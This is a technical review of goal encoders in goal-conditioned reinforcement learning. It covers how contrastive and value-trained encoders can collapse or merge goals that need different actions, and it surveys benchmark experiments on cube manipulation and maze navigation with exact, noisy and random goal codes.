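An encoder can lose information about goals in a way that is visible in its embeddings as a whole. *iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2024) formally defines two cases. In complete collapse, the encoder outputs the same vector for every input. In dimensional collapse, its outputs vary but span fewer dimensions than the embedding space has.

Contrastive training discourages complete collapse, where every goal has the same embedding. Positive and negative goals then get the same score, and the objective can be at most 2 log ½, or about −1.39. An encoder that separates positive from negative goals even slightly can exceed this value.

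Negatives do not necessarily spread the embeddings over all dimensions. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR, a contrastive image model, on the ImageNet photo collection, using two distorted versions of the same photo as each positive pair. Each embedding had 128 numbers, but the embeddings did not vary at all along several independent directions.

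They explain this with two mechanisms, which they derive for simple linear networks. In a network with one layer of weights W, training changes the weights at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=W(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1)$$

Σ₀ measures how much different images vary along each input direction, and Σ₁ measures how much the distortions change a single image. Where the distortions vary more than the images do, Σ₀ − Σ₁ is negative and the weights shrink towards zero, so the encoder drops those features.

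Weaker distortions avoid this, but a network with two or more layers can still collapse. After the layers align, each direction has a strength in both layers, and each strength grows at a rate proportional to itself times the square of the other. If the two strengths are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to x³, where x is their shared value. With a proportionality constant of 1, a direction that starts at 0.5 reaches about 2.24 after 1.9 units of time, while one that starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.102. Since the signal passes through both layers, each direction contributes x², so the ratio between the two contributions rises from 25 to about 480. In real training the growth slows, but weak directions can remain far behind.

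This evidence comes from image encoders and small linear models. Jing and colleagues also assume that one encoder processes both halves of a pair, while contrastive reinforcement learning uses two different encoders. The second mechanism may well apply to contrastive reinforcement learning too, but they did not test this.

The ideal score suggests that goal encoders have a counterpart to the first mechanism. Suppose a robot pushes a cup carelessly, so that the cup ends up at a random angle whatever the robot does. The angle then has the same distribution after a given action as it has among random goals, so it cancels out of p(g | s, a)/p(g). The encoder can drop the angle without lowering the objective. If a user later asks for the handle to point left, the critic may give that goal the same score as one with the handle pointing right. A more careful policy could control the angle, but the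 agent has no data from such a policy.

### Finding merged goals from the embeddings

A small linear encoder shows how dimensional collapse merges goals. It takes a target position (x, y, z) and outputs three numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x+z\\y\\x+y+z\end{pmatrix}$$

The third output is the sum of the other two, so the outputs span only two dimensions and the matrix has rank 2. The encoder maps the targets (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) to the same output, (4, 2, 6). It does the same for any two targets with equal y and equal x + z, as the sum encoder did for goals on a diagonal.

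The variance of each output does not reveal the problem. If x, y and z vary independently with variance 1, the outputs have variances of 2, 1 and 3, all comfortably above zero. The covariance matrix, which also records how the outputs vary together, does reveal it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&1&1\\2&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values, which give the variance along three independent directions, are about 4.73, 1.27 and 0. The zero marks the lost dimension.

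In real encoders, singular values are often tiny but not exactly zero, so effective rank is more informative than a count of the nonzero values. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Three equal values give an effective rank of 3, while the values in this example give about 1.7 because most of the variation lies along a single direction.

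A low rank isn't necessarily a fault, since an encoder for positions on a flat table may need only a few of its 64 dimensions. Scannell and colleagues note that a compact representation is often the aim. A full-rank encoder can still map different goals to the same output, because real encoders are not linear. For example, an encoder that outputs (|x|, y) uses both of its dimensions but merges (3, 1) with (−3, 1).

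The choice of goals to measure also matters. In the first example, the training goals lie on a diagonal and require only a rank of 1, so the loss of information shows up only when the sample includes off-diagonal goals. A more direct check is to compare the embeddings of pairs of goals that require different behaviour, including goals outside the support.

### Collapse measurements in agents

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues tested whether the encoders in C-TeC, a contrastive reinforcement learning agent, collapse to a constant vector. C-TeC explores by seeking states whose futures its encoders predict poorly. Its policy receives no goal, but one of its two encoders processes future states in the same way as a goal encoder. In three simulated robot environments, the variance of the embeddings stayed steady for most of training, and the team concluded that the encoders had not collapsed.

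That rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. C-TeC scales its embeddings to length 1, so their total variance is 1 minus the squared length of their average. If half of the embeddings pointed one way and half the opposite way, the average would be zero and the total variance would be 1, its maximum, even though the embeddings occupied a single dimension.

No one appears to have published measurements of the rank or singular values of a contrastive agent's goal embeddings. The closest evidence comes from agents rewarded for one task. Scannell and colleagues trained such agents to predict future embeddings without a contrastive loss, and rounded each embedding to a finite set of values to keep the embeddings' rank high. They found that dimensional collapse was often harmless but could prevent an agent from learning some of the more complex tasks. It remains unclear how often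 collapse merges goals in contrastive agents.

### Encoders that respect rotation

Building a known symmetry into the network can constrain the embeddings of new goals. If a robot arm works on an open table, rotating the whole scene should rotate the best action by the same angle. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, designed encoders that follow this rule for rotations in 45-degree steps.

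Each embedding consists of groups of eight numbers, and rotating the input by 45 degrees shifts every group along by one place. The score, which is the inner product of the state-action and goal embeddings, therefore stays the same when the state, action and goal all rotate together. For example, in a simpler version with four rotations, a state-action embedding of (1, 0, 2, 0) and a goal embedding of (3, 1, 0, 0) have an inner product of 3. A quarter turn changes them to (0, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1, 0), whose inner product is also 3. The policy network follows a matching rule, so its horizontal movement rotates with the scene.

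This rule determines scores that the contrastive objective does not. An agent trained on a goal to the north also gets the correct score for the matching goal to the east, if the rest of the scene rotates too. On the open plane used by Yang and colleagues, an agent trained on the upper half of the circle could handle the lower half, because a half-turn maps one onto the other. The rule does not help with a goal twice as far away, or with a cup that combines colour and shape in a new way. It can also produce wrong scores if a wall stands on only one side of the table.

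Tangri and colleagues did not hold out a region of goals, so their experiments do not directly test this advantage. They evaluated the agents on 50 random goals per task, given as states or camera images. Their method usually learned faster and succeeded more often than ordinary contrastive learning. With offline data from five demonstrations, it reached 90% success at moving the arm to a target, compared with 57% for the ordinary method. With ten demonstrations, the rates were 97% and 90%. On pushing a block with 50 demonstrations, they were 47% and 41%. The method helped less on a bin task in which the goal position hardly varied, and an ordinary contrastive agent with a distance-based score did best there.

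One of their comparisons is close to a deliberate test of goal aliasing. They built a critic in which each encoder ignored rotation separately, by pooling each group of eight numbers into one. The targets (3, 1) and (−1, 3), which are a quarter turn apart, therefore had identical embeddings. This critic did much worse than the one that kept the eight numbers, even though both versions used an ordinary policy network that received the raw goal. Giving the policy the exact goal evidently did not make up for a critic that scored different goals alike. But the pooling also removed the direction of the state and action, so merged goals may not explain the whole drop in performance.

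### Giving the policy a direction

A direction-conditioned policy receives the direction and length of the difference between two embeddings instead of the raw goal. The agent computes this difference by encoding its current position and the goal with the same encoder, ψ, and subtracting one embedding from the other.

This could help with some unfamiliar goals. If ψ preserves straight lines, a goal 9 metres to the north has the same direction as one 3 metres to the north, and only the length is new. But it also makes the agent depend on ψ whenever it acts. The paper warns that the direction to a goal outside the agent's experience may be unreliable early in training. During training, the agent avoids this by heading for states it has already visited. Once training ends, it heads straight for the requested goal, so if that goal is outside its experience, it relies on the kind of embedding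 that the training procedure was designed to avoid.

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the new input improved final success on seven of nine simulated tasks. On the easiest pushing task, success rose from 4.4% to 55.4%. A raw-goal policy with the same number of parameters reached 4.7%, so the larger network does not explain the gain. On a task that required a four-legged robot to move a ball, success fell from 22.6% to 12.9%. A variant that pursued the final goal throughout training scored 21.4% there, which suggests that the choice of training targets caused most of the drop. In all nine tasks, the test goals were coordinates from the usual range, with no region held out.

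The embeddings also reflected walls better. In a U-shaped maze, the correlation between embedding distances and true path lengths was 0.76, compared with 0.47 for ordinary contrastive learning. Yet success at reaching familiar goals, averaged over training, was almost the same, at about 85% for both methods.

Further tests show what can happen when the embedding is wrong. The researchers changed only the direction given to trained policies for a wheeled robot in a maze. Success was 45.8% with the learned direction and 0.2% with the reversed one. Success also fell substantially when they gave the policies the direction to a different goal. In a puck-pushing task, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often. The robot kept part of its skill but could no longer direct it towards the goal. This resembles pursuit of a wrong goal, but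 the results do not include where the puck ended up.

A merged embedding could also make the agent stop too early. With the three-number encoder above, an agent at (1, 2, 3) with the goal (3, 2, 1) computes a difference of zero. The policy still receives the agent's true state, but the direction and distance are both zero, as they would be at the goal, so the agent may stay where it is.

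## Cube manipulation: value-trained encoders that merge different goals

Many offline agents train their goal encoder to help predict values. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) show that such an encoder can allow exact value predictions and still merge goals that need opposite actions. In their tests with simulated robot arms rearranging cubes, training the encoder to predict actions instead of values raised success from 16% to 41% on one three-cube dataset. The test goals resemble those in the dataset, so the results are evidence about familiar goals.

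### HIQL: two policies that share an encoder

The cube experiments build on *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a two-level agent designed for distant goals. A high-level policy picks a subgoal, a state about k steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the movements that lead there. If the goal is to move a cube to the far side of the table, the subgoal might be the gripper closed around the cube.

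Two levels help because value estimates are noisy for distant goals. A single step hardly changes the value of a goal 100 steps away, so noise can hide which step is better. Subgoals differ more in value than single steps do, and the low-level policy only needs values for a nearby target. Park and colleagues calculate the benefit for an agent on a line, assuming noise grows in proportion to distance. With a goal 100 steps away and noise of 10%, a single policy picks the wrong direction 44% of the time, while a two-level agent with subgoals 10 steps away errs at most 16% of the time.

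A subgoal can be a whole camera image, which is hard to predict, so the high-level policy outputs a short code for it instead. Training has two parts:

1. The encoder and the value network learn together, using the same asymmetric loss as GCIVL. In the version that Hyeon and colleagues study, the encoder receives both the current state s and the goal g, and the value network receives s and the code φ(s, g).
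2. The two policies learn from the same data while the encoder stays fixed. The low-level policy imitates recorded actions, given the code of a later state. The high-level policy learns to output that code, given the final goal. Both give more weight to examples in which the value rose.

The encoder therefore learns nothing from the recorded actions. This design is still used in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains its encoder only through the value loss and blocks the policies' losses from changing it.

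### Two goals at the same distance

Suppose an agent lives on a line of numbered cells and can move one cell left or right. It gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The best possible value is then

$$V^*(s,g)=-\frac{1-\gamma^{|s-g|}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, a goal one step away has a value of −1 and a goal two steps away has a value of −1.9. The value doesn't depend on the direction of the goal, so an encoder that outputs only the distance |s − g| keeps all the information needed to predict it.

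From cell 5, goals 4 and 6 both get the code 1. The value of −1 is correct for both, but reaching goal 6 requires a step right and reaching goal 4 requires a step left. The policy receives the same state and code for both goals, so it has to respond to them in the same way. If it steps right, it moves away from goal 4. If it chooses between the two steps at random, it is wrong half the time. In a version with continuous movements, a policy that learned the average of the two steps would stand still.

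An encoder that outputs s − g gives the two goals different codes, −1 and 1, and predicts values as well as one that merges them, so the value loss doesn't favor it. The goals on a diagonal had the same kind of ambiguity, but it appeared only when the agent was given an unfamiliar goal. On the number line, the ambiguity can occur even when both goals are in the training set.

The merger depends on the encoder receiving the current state. If an encoder that receives only the goal gave goals 4 and 6 the same code, the value network would have to give them equal values from every cell. But from cell 4, the value is 0 for goal 4 and −1.9 for goal 6. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a goal-only encoder must give each goal its own code if it allows exact values from every state and the value is 0 only at the goal.

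This helps explain why *Dual Goal Representations* can claim that its codes, which also draw on value information, provably contain enough information for an optimal policy. An agent can find the right direction by comparing a goal's values from neighbouring cells, but not from its value at the current cell alone. Hyeon and colleagues consider it a drawback that each goal gets its own code, because such a code must also keep details that are irrelevant to control. Real value estimates are approximate, so a goal-only encoder may still merge goals whose values are nearly the same everywhere.

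### Modelling error and representation error

Let S be the state, G the goal, A the best action and Z the code φ(S, G). Hyeon and colleagues compare the best action probabilities, P(A | S, G), with those of the low-level policy, π(A | S, Z). Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Its average, the policy's risk, splits into two parts:

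$$\mathcal R=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(A\mid S,Z)\,\|\,\pi(A\mid S,Z)\big)\big]}_{\text{modelling error}}+\underbrace{I(A;G\mid S,Z)}_{\text{representation error}}$$

The modelling error is the gap between the policy and the best policy that uses only the state and the code. The representation error is a conditional mutual information that measures how much information the goal adds about the best action once the state and the code are known.

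In the number-line example, suppose the two goals are equally common, the encoder keeps only the distance, and the policy steps right 90% of the time. The modelling error is 0.51 and the representation error is log 2, or 0.69, so the risk is 1.20. More data can teach the policy that each direction is correct half the time, which reduces the modelling error to 0. The representation error remains however much data is added, because the policy receives the same input for both goals. Retraining the encoder on more data may not help either, since the distance encoder already minimises the value loss.

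Hyeon and colleagues call a code action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) is 0. They call it value-sufficient if I(V; G | S, Z) is 0, which means that the state and the code determine the value V exactly. For any value-sufficient code, they show that

$$\underbrace{I(A;G\mid S,Z)}_{\text{missing from the code}}=\underbrace{I(A;G\mid S,V)}_{\text{left open by the value}}-\underbrace{I(A;Z\mid S,V)}_{\text{resolved by the code}}$$

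Knowing only the state and the value can leave the action uncertain, and knowing the goal as well would reduce that uncertainty. From cell 5, the reduction is 0.69. The code s − g gives the same reduction, and the code |s − g| gives none. A value-trained encoder can therefore distinguish goals that have the same value but need different actions, but its loss does not require it to.

### A small grid with exact measurements

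Hyeon and colleagues next built a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent picks up and places two cubes. It has 4,352 states and 32 goals, and each goal is to put a particular cube in a particular cell. The team used exhaustive search to find the shortest solution from every state, so they could calculate the best actions and the missing information exactly.

They compared encoders written by hand, including these four:

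| What the code keeps | Missing action information | Missing value information |
|---|---|---|
| Full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| Directions without distances | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| Distances without directions | 0.08 | 0 |
| The value alone | 0.23 | 0 |

They also generated 2,000 random encoders. With each encoder they tested, the agent used a policy that averages the best actions for all goals sharing a code. This policy has no modelling error, so any failure comes from the encoder. Over 600 tasks with 50 attempts each, success was much more closely related to how much action information the codes lacked than to how much value information they lacked. Agents that received only directions tended to succeed, although their codes were poor guides to value.

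The team acknowledges that the strength of that correlation depends on which encoders are in the collection. It is safer to conclude that an encoder can lose either kind of information while keeping the other. The test covers every goal on the grid, so none of the failures comes from an unfamiliar goal.

### Cubes with perfect subgoals

The larger experiments use the cube tasks in *OGBench*, in which a robot arm must move cubes into a requested arrangement. A two-level agent can fail because the high-level policy picks bad subgoals or because the low-level policy can't reach good ones. To isolate the low-level policy, Hyeon and colleagues replaced the high-level policy's subgoals with states from an optimal trajectory.

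With a value-trained encoder, the low-level policy rarely succeeded, even when given perfect subgoals. It did far better with an actor-trained encoder, which learns together with the low-level policy to predict actions.

A badly trained value function could have explained the failure, so the team also measured its order consistency, the share of points on an optimal trajectory at which the state k steps later has a higher value. The share was high, so the value network had learned which states were closer to the goal.

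A value function can rank the states along a good route correctly and still be wrong about states beside it. The cube experiment therefore shows that control can be poor even when the value function is reasonably good. The evidence that control can fail with exact values comes from the number line and the small grid.

A similar test in mazes had the opposite result. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of eight maze tasks. With perfect subgoals, its success rate was around 90%, so the high-level policy had caused most of the failures. An encoding that kept only distance would not distinguish the maze cell ahead from the cell behind. The low-level policy's input must therefore have retained some information about direction, so value training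 evidently does not always remove it.

### Training the encoder to predict actions

Actor training minimises the average of −log π(A | S, φ(S, G)), which is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability. If the recorded actions are optimal, this loss equals the policy's risk plus H(A | S, G), the randomness that remains in the best action when the goal is known. The modelling error cannot be negative, so

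$$I(A;G\mid S,Z)\le \text{loss}-H(A\mid S,G)$$

On the number line, the goal determines the best action and H is 0, so an average loss of 0.05 means the code is missing at most 0.05 of the action information. With the distance encoder and equally common goals, the loss can't fall below 0.69.

Real datasets contain poor actions, so the method gives more weight to actions with better estimated outcomes. This weighting only approximates the optimal data that the theorem assumes, and the team warns that limited data may widen the gap between the theorem and practice. An earlier method in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal Conditioned Policies* (2019) similarly treats two goals as different if a trained policy takes different actions for them.

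An encoder can also learn the distinction from action values. From cell 5, stepping right is worth −1 if the goal is 6 and −2.71 if the goal is 4, so merging the two goals causes prediction errors. With this kind of encoder and near-optimal data, Hyeon and colleagues' agent succeeded 42% of the time with two cubes and 32% with three, compared with 42% and 41% for the actor-trained encoder and 26% and 16% for the value-trained one. The action-value encoder outperformed the value-trained one without being trained jointly with the policy, so joint training is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of the actor-trained encoder.

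### Results on the full benchmark

The next table gives success rates for complete agents, in which the high-level policy predicts the subgoals. The "noisy" data contain more random movements than the near-optimal "play" data. The scene tasks involve other objects as well as a cube. Each result is an average over eight training runs, or three for the tasks with images. A dash means no result was reported.

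| Dataset | Raw goal | Value-trained encoder | Actor-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, play | 27% | 26% | 42% |
| Two cubes, noisy | 24% | 25% | 29% |
| Three cubes, play | 23% | 16% | 41% |
| Three cubes, noisy | 6% | 9% | 19% |
| Four cubes, play | – | 1% | 28% |
| Four cubes, noisy | – | 2% | 8% |
| Scene, play | – | 56% | 78% |
| Cube from images, play | – | 5% | 53% |
| Scene from images, play | – | 23% | 53% |

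The actor-trained encoder did better in every row. With two cubes, however, a raw goal did no better than a value-trained code, even though the raw goal keeps all the action information. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to the high-level policy, which must predict every detail of a raw subgoal, including irrelevant ones. A useful code has to be easy to predict as well as action-sufficient.

Some of the gain may therefore come from actor-trained codes being easier for the high-level policy to predict. In the two-cube task, its average squared error was 0.30 for actor-trained codes and 0.53 for value-trained ones. With three cubes, the errors were 0.45 and 0.66. These numbers are comparable only if the two encoders spread their codes over similar distances.

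The team also tried a more flexible policy, which can represent several good actions instead of one average. This should reduce modelling error but leave representation error unchanged. With value-trained codes, it made almost no difference on the cube tasks, as expected from the theory if lost distinctions were the main problem. But the gain with actor-trained codes was also small, and the flexible policy raised the value-trained result on the scene task from 56% to 69%.

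Using two levels does not always help, either. A single policy trained with action values and no separate encoder succeeded 69% of the time on two-cube play data, compared with 42% for the two-level agent. With four cubes, the single policy succeeded only 1% of the time.

### Would an actor-trained encoder separate new goals?

Aliasing can occur among training goals even when their values are exact, so an agent can confuse two goals that are both familiar. Reducing the shift between training and test goals would not fix this kind of error. Aliasing also does not require dimensional collapse, because a code can use all its dimensions and still omit the direction.

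Some mergers are harmless. From cell 5, goals 6 and 9 both require a step to the right, so they can share a code. An encoder that receives the current state can give them different codes once the agent reaches cell 6.

Actor training does not guarantee that the encoder will distinguish unseen goals. Its bound averages over the training distribution, so it does not constrain goals that have zero probability there, and the contrastive objective has the same limitation. In the earlier diagonal example, the encoder x + y is action-sufficient for the training goals but maps (3,1) and (2,2) to the same value.

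An actor-trained encoder may still generalise well if it learns a simple rule such as s − g. In the cube experiments, the actor trained only on goals from later in the same trajectory as the state. The value network also trained on random goals from the whole dataset, which made up 30% of its examples. The two encoders therefore differed in their training goals as well as their loss.

The cube tests do not establish how either encoder handles new goals. Each environment has five test arrangements, with 20 attempts at each. The training data came from placing cubes at random positions, and the team did not exclude any region of the table or type of arrangement, so a test arrangement may be new only in its exact combination of cube positions.

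No published experiment appears to have compared value-trained and actor-trained encoders on goals deliberately excluded from training. Yang and colleagues excluded goals on one side of a table but represented goals as raw coordinates. A direct test could use the same split with both encoders, supply perfect subgoals on the untrained side, and check which goals each encoder maps to nearly identical codes. It would also need to record where the cubes end up, because the success rates that Hyeon and colleagues report do not distinguish an arm that builds the wrong arrangement from one that fails to move the cubes.

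## Maze navigation with an exact goal representation

The distance encoder on the number line failed because it kept only the distance from the agent's current cell to the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* proposes a code that keeps the distance to the goal from every state. In a maze with a known map, a computer can calculate these distances exactly, so researchers could measure how much an exact code helps an agent. In most comparisons the exact code helped little, and codes with badly wrong distances worked about as well. But all the tests used the kinds of goals that the training data cover, and the wrong codes probably still differed between goals.

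### A goal as a list of distances

The temporal distance d*(s, g) is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from s to g. When outcomes are random, it is the base-γ logarithm of the best achievable value. The dual representation of g is the list of distances from every state to g.

In a corridor of five cells, goal 4 has the code (3, 2, 1, 0, 1) and goal 2 has the code (1, 0, 1, 2, 3). Both goals are one step from cell 3, but an agent there can tell them apart by comparing the entries for the two neighbouring cells. For goal 4, the entry for cell 4 is 0 and the entry for cell 2 is 2, so the agent should step right. For goal 2, these two entries are swapped, so it should step left.

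The paper's sufficiency theorem generalises this comparison. If f is the goal's list of distances and s′ is the next state, the best action maximises the average of γ^f(s′). An optimal policy therefore needs only the current state and the code, though the theorem does not guarantee that a network will find that policy.

A second theorem shows that the goal representation ignores irrelevant detail. Suppose each camera image shows exactly one arrangement of objects, and success depends only on the arrangement. Any given state is then equally far from two photographs of the same arrangement in different light, so the photographs have the same code. This is harmless because both require the same behaviour.

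Both theorems assume exact distances, which an agent in a large environment doesn't have. The practical method trains a value network of the form ψ(s)·φ(g) on the dataset, with an asymmetric loss like GCIVL's. If this product is correct for every state s, the vector φ(g) determines all the distances to g. A separate algorithm then uses φ(g), usually 256 numbers, to train the policy. For goals outside the training distribution, φ(g) again depends on how the network generalises.

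### Gains on puzzles, mazes and cubes

The first test of exact distances used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button toggles it and its neighbours. Each board's code listed its distances from 64 random boards. Agents given these codes learned faster and solved more puzzles than agents given the raw boards. The raw board already identifies the goal completely, so the gain came from how the code arranged the information. However, the code replaced both the current board and the goal board, so the experiment does not show which replacement helped.

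On 13 OGBench tasks with numerical states, GCIVL averaged 41% success with learned dual codes and 34% with raw goals. The contrastive agent averaged 39% and 33%, respectively. With GCIVL, dual codes raised success at moving two cubes from 35% to 60% but lowered success at dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot from 47% to 31%.

With camera images, agents using dual codes matched or beat the alternatives on five of seven tasks but scored zero on two button puzzles, where agents using raw images scored 22% and 65%. The team suspects that the network design caused the zeros, because a dual code requires separate encoders for the state and the goal. The raw-image agent also fell to zero when it had to encode the state and goal images separately.

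Only one test altered the goals themselves, by adding random noise to the test goals in a maze task and two manipulation tasks. Performance held up better with dual codes than with raw goals. This is some evidence about unfamiliar goals, but a noisy copy of a familiar goal differs much less from the training goals than a goal from an excluded region does.

### From short journeys to long ones

Temporal distances obey the triangle inequality, the rule that Ke and colleagues built into their network. For any waypoint w:

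$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$$

A quasimetric is a distance function that obeys the triangle inequality but, unlike an ordinary metric, can give different distances in the two directions between a pair of points, as a maze with a one-way door requires.

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) use quasimetrics to explain how an agent trained on nearby goals could reach distant ones. They call a policy planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether it is given the final goal or a waypoint on a shortest route to that goal. They prove that a suitable quasimetric policy has this property.

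If such a policy is optimal for every pair of states up to 5 steps apart, it is also optimal for goals up to 10 steps away. A goal 10 steps away has a waypoint 5 steps away on a shortest route, and the policy takes the best action towards that waypoint. Planning invariance means that it takes the same action towards the goal. The goal is then 9 steps away, and the argument applies again. The same reasoning extends to goals 20 and then 40 steps away.

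The theorem assumes that the policy can already handle short journeys everywhere, which is a demanding requirement. Myers and colleagues say they consider only unseen pairs of distant states and goals, not completely unseen states. An agent trained only on the right side of a table has not learned short movements on the left, so the theorem does not apply to goals there.

A distance function can also satisfy the triangle inequality and still be wrong. For example, it might treat a corridor of cells 0 to 6 as part of a loop of eight cells. The triangle inequality then holds throughout, and cells up to four steps apart have the correct distance, but the distance from cell 0 to cell 6 is 2 instead of 6. Stepping right to cell 1 appears to increase the distance to 3, so an agent in cell 0 with cell 6 as its goal prefers to push against the end wall. The theorem excludes this case because it requires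 optimal behaviour for any pair of cells with a small estimated distance. A network trained only on short journeys may not meet that condition.

### Exact distances in place of learned ones

If agents need accurate distances, exact ones should improve their performance. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* tested this in five deterministic OGBench mazes. The researchers divided each maze into small cells, picked 64 or 256 landmark states from the dataset, and used the map to calculate the shortest path from each landmark to every cell. A goal's exact code is its list of distances from the landmarks. The researchers replaced the learned dual code with this exact code and left the rest of the training unchanged.

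The table gives success rates in percent. "Contrastive" is an offline version of the contrastive agent described earlier. "Ant" is the four-legged robot.

| Maze and algorithm | Learned code | Exact code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium, GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large, GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
| Ant, medium, GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
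| Ant, large, GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium, GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
| Point, medium, contrastive | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large, contrastive | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium, contrastive | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Ant, large, contrastive | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

Six of the nine intervals include zero. In the other three comparisons, exact distances helped twice and hurt once. GCIVL averaged 48% with exact codes and 51% with learned ones. The contrastive agent averaged 68.4% with exact codes and 62.5% with learned ones, a difference that comes mostly from the medium point maze.

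These results rule out a large, consistent benefit from exact codes in this set-up, but they do not show that the two codes are equally good. Each average comes from only two to eight training runs, and some intervals are wide. In the large point maze, the contrastive result is compatible with anything from a 19-point loss to a 34-point gain.

The exact code also gives some different goals the same representation. All positions within a cell share a code, and a position inside a wall gets the code of a nearby free cell. An agent given a goal inside a wall would therefore probably head for that free cell, with nothing to indicate that the goal was impossible to reach. The experiments did not include goals inside walls.

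### Wrong distances

The researchers then added random noise to the exact codes, either to every distance or only to the longest quarter. They kept the same noise throughout training, so each goal still had one fixed code.

To measure the damage, they used each code to reconstruct the distance from a state s to the goal g:

$$\hat d(s,g)=\min_i\big[d(a_i,s)+\varphi_i(g)\big]$$

Here aᵢ is the i-th landmark and φᵢ(g) is the matching entry in the goal's code. The formula gives the length of the shortest route that passes through a landmark. The researchers compared these reconstructed distances with the true ones using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and negative when the order tends to be reversed.

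With the strongest noise on far distances, the correlation for distant goals fell from 1.00 to −0.41, while the correlation for nearby goals stayed at 0.997. Yet success in the large ant maze fell by 6.4 points for GCIVL and 5.1 for the contrastive agent. Across all sixteen noise settings in that maze, average success stayed within 7.6 points of the result with undamaged codes, and every interval for the difference included zero.

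However, a drop of 6.4 points is about a fifth of GCIVL's 30% baseline, and the researchers don't claim that performance was exactly flat. The contrastive agent was also an exception in the large point maze, where it scored 43% with undamaged codes and between 15% and 32% with damaged ones. The researchers draw no conclusion from this, because results varied widely between runs and they tested each damaged code in only two runs.

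In the most extreme test, the researchers replaced GCIVL's goal codes with random vectors, one for each cell in the large ant maze. Each vector identified its cell but contained no information about distances. The success rate was 31.9%, almost the same as with learned or exact codes. The researchers conclude that these agents extract little more from the goal than its identity.

### Did any of the damaged codes merge goals?

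The way the codes are built suggests that they did not. In the five-cell corridor, noise on the farthest distance might change goal 4's code from (3, 2, 1, 0, 1) to (0.4, 2, 1, 0, 1). The code now wrongly places cell 1 beside the goal, but no other goal has the same code. In the large ant maze, each code has 256 entries, with separate noise for each landmark and goal cell. Two cells are extremely unlikely to receive the same damaged code, because all 256 entries would have to match. The random codes are distinct for the same reason.

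This is an inference from the method, not a reported measurement. If it is right, the experiments show that agents tolerate wrong geometry, but they do not show that agents tolerate merged goals. The results would then be compatible with Hyeon and colleagues' finding that an encoder can do harm by merging goals that need different actions. Researchers could test this directly by giving two distant cells the same random vector and checking whether the agent goes to the wrong one.

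Random codes should also be much less useful for new goals. Neighbouring cells have unrelated random codes, so the agent has to learn what each one means from training data. If training excluded a region of the maze, a random code for a cell in that region would carry no information about its location. An exact code would still resemble the codes of nearby familiar cells, so geometry could matter far more for an out-of-support goal than it did in this experiment. The paper describes its five test goals per maze as held out, but the experiment did not remove a region of goals from the dataset.

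### The agent's own position

Attaching the same random vectors to the agent's current state instead of its goal greatly increased GCIVL's success rate in the large ant maze, to about 71%. Attaching exact distances to the state gave about 65%, and adding noise to those distances improved the result further.

These vectors require a map, so the researchers also tried a method that does not. They formed 128 random combinations of the agent's coordinates and added the sine and cosine of each, called Fourier features, to the agent's input. With a wavelength of 8 cells, for example, position 3 gives (0.71, −0.71), position 4 gives (0, −1) and position 7 gives (−0.71, 0.71). Nearby positions have similar features, and positions half a wavelength apart have opposite ones.

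With these features and the learned goal code, GCIVL's success rose from 32% to 84% in the large ant maze and roughly doubled in the humanoid maze. Longer wavelengths worked best. Simply rescaling the coordinates reduced success in the ant maze to 7%.

One plausible reason is that only two of the ant's 29 input numbers give its position, so the network may underuse them. The changes did not help in the point mazes, which have only four input numbers. The researchers tested several explanations but say the exact mechanism remains unknown. Their method has not been shown to help with manipulation, and they did not test it with camera images.

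The goal code still made some difference. With Fourier features, GCIVL scored 71% with raw goals, about 13 points less than with learned dual codes. The code's accuracy also mattered more when the network combined state and goal through cross-attention, which lets the current state determine how much weight each entry in the goal code gets. With cross-attention in both the value network and the policy, success rose from 30% to 63% with exact codes, but only from 32% to 36% with learned ones. The comparison may also favour exact codes because each of their entries refers to a particular landmark, unlike the entries in a learned code.

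An agent that fails to reach a new goal may therefore have a problem with its state input rather than its goal encoder. A test of new goals should also include familiar goals in the same maze, to check whether the agent can use its own position well enough to reach them.

### Goal embeddings that change with the state

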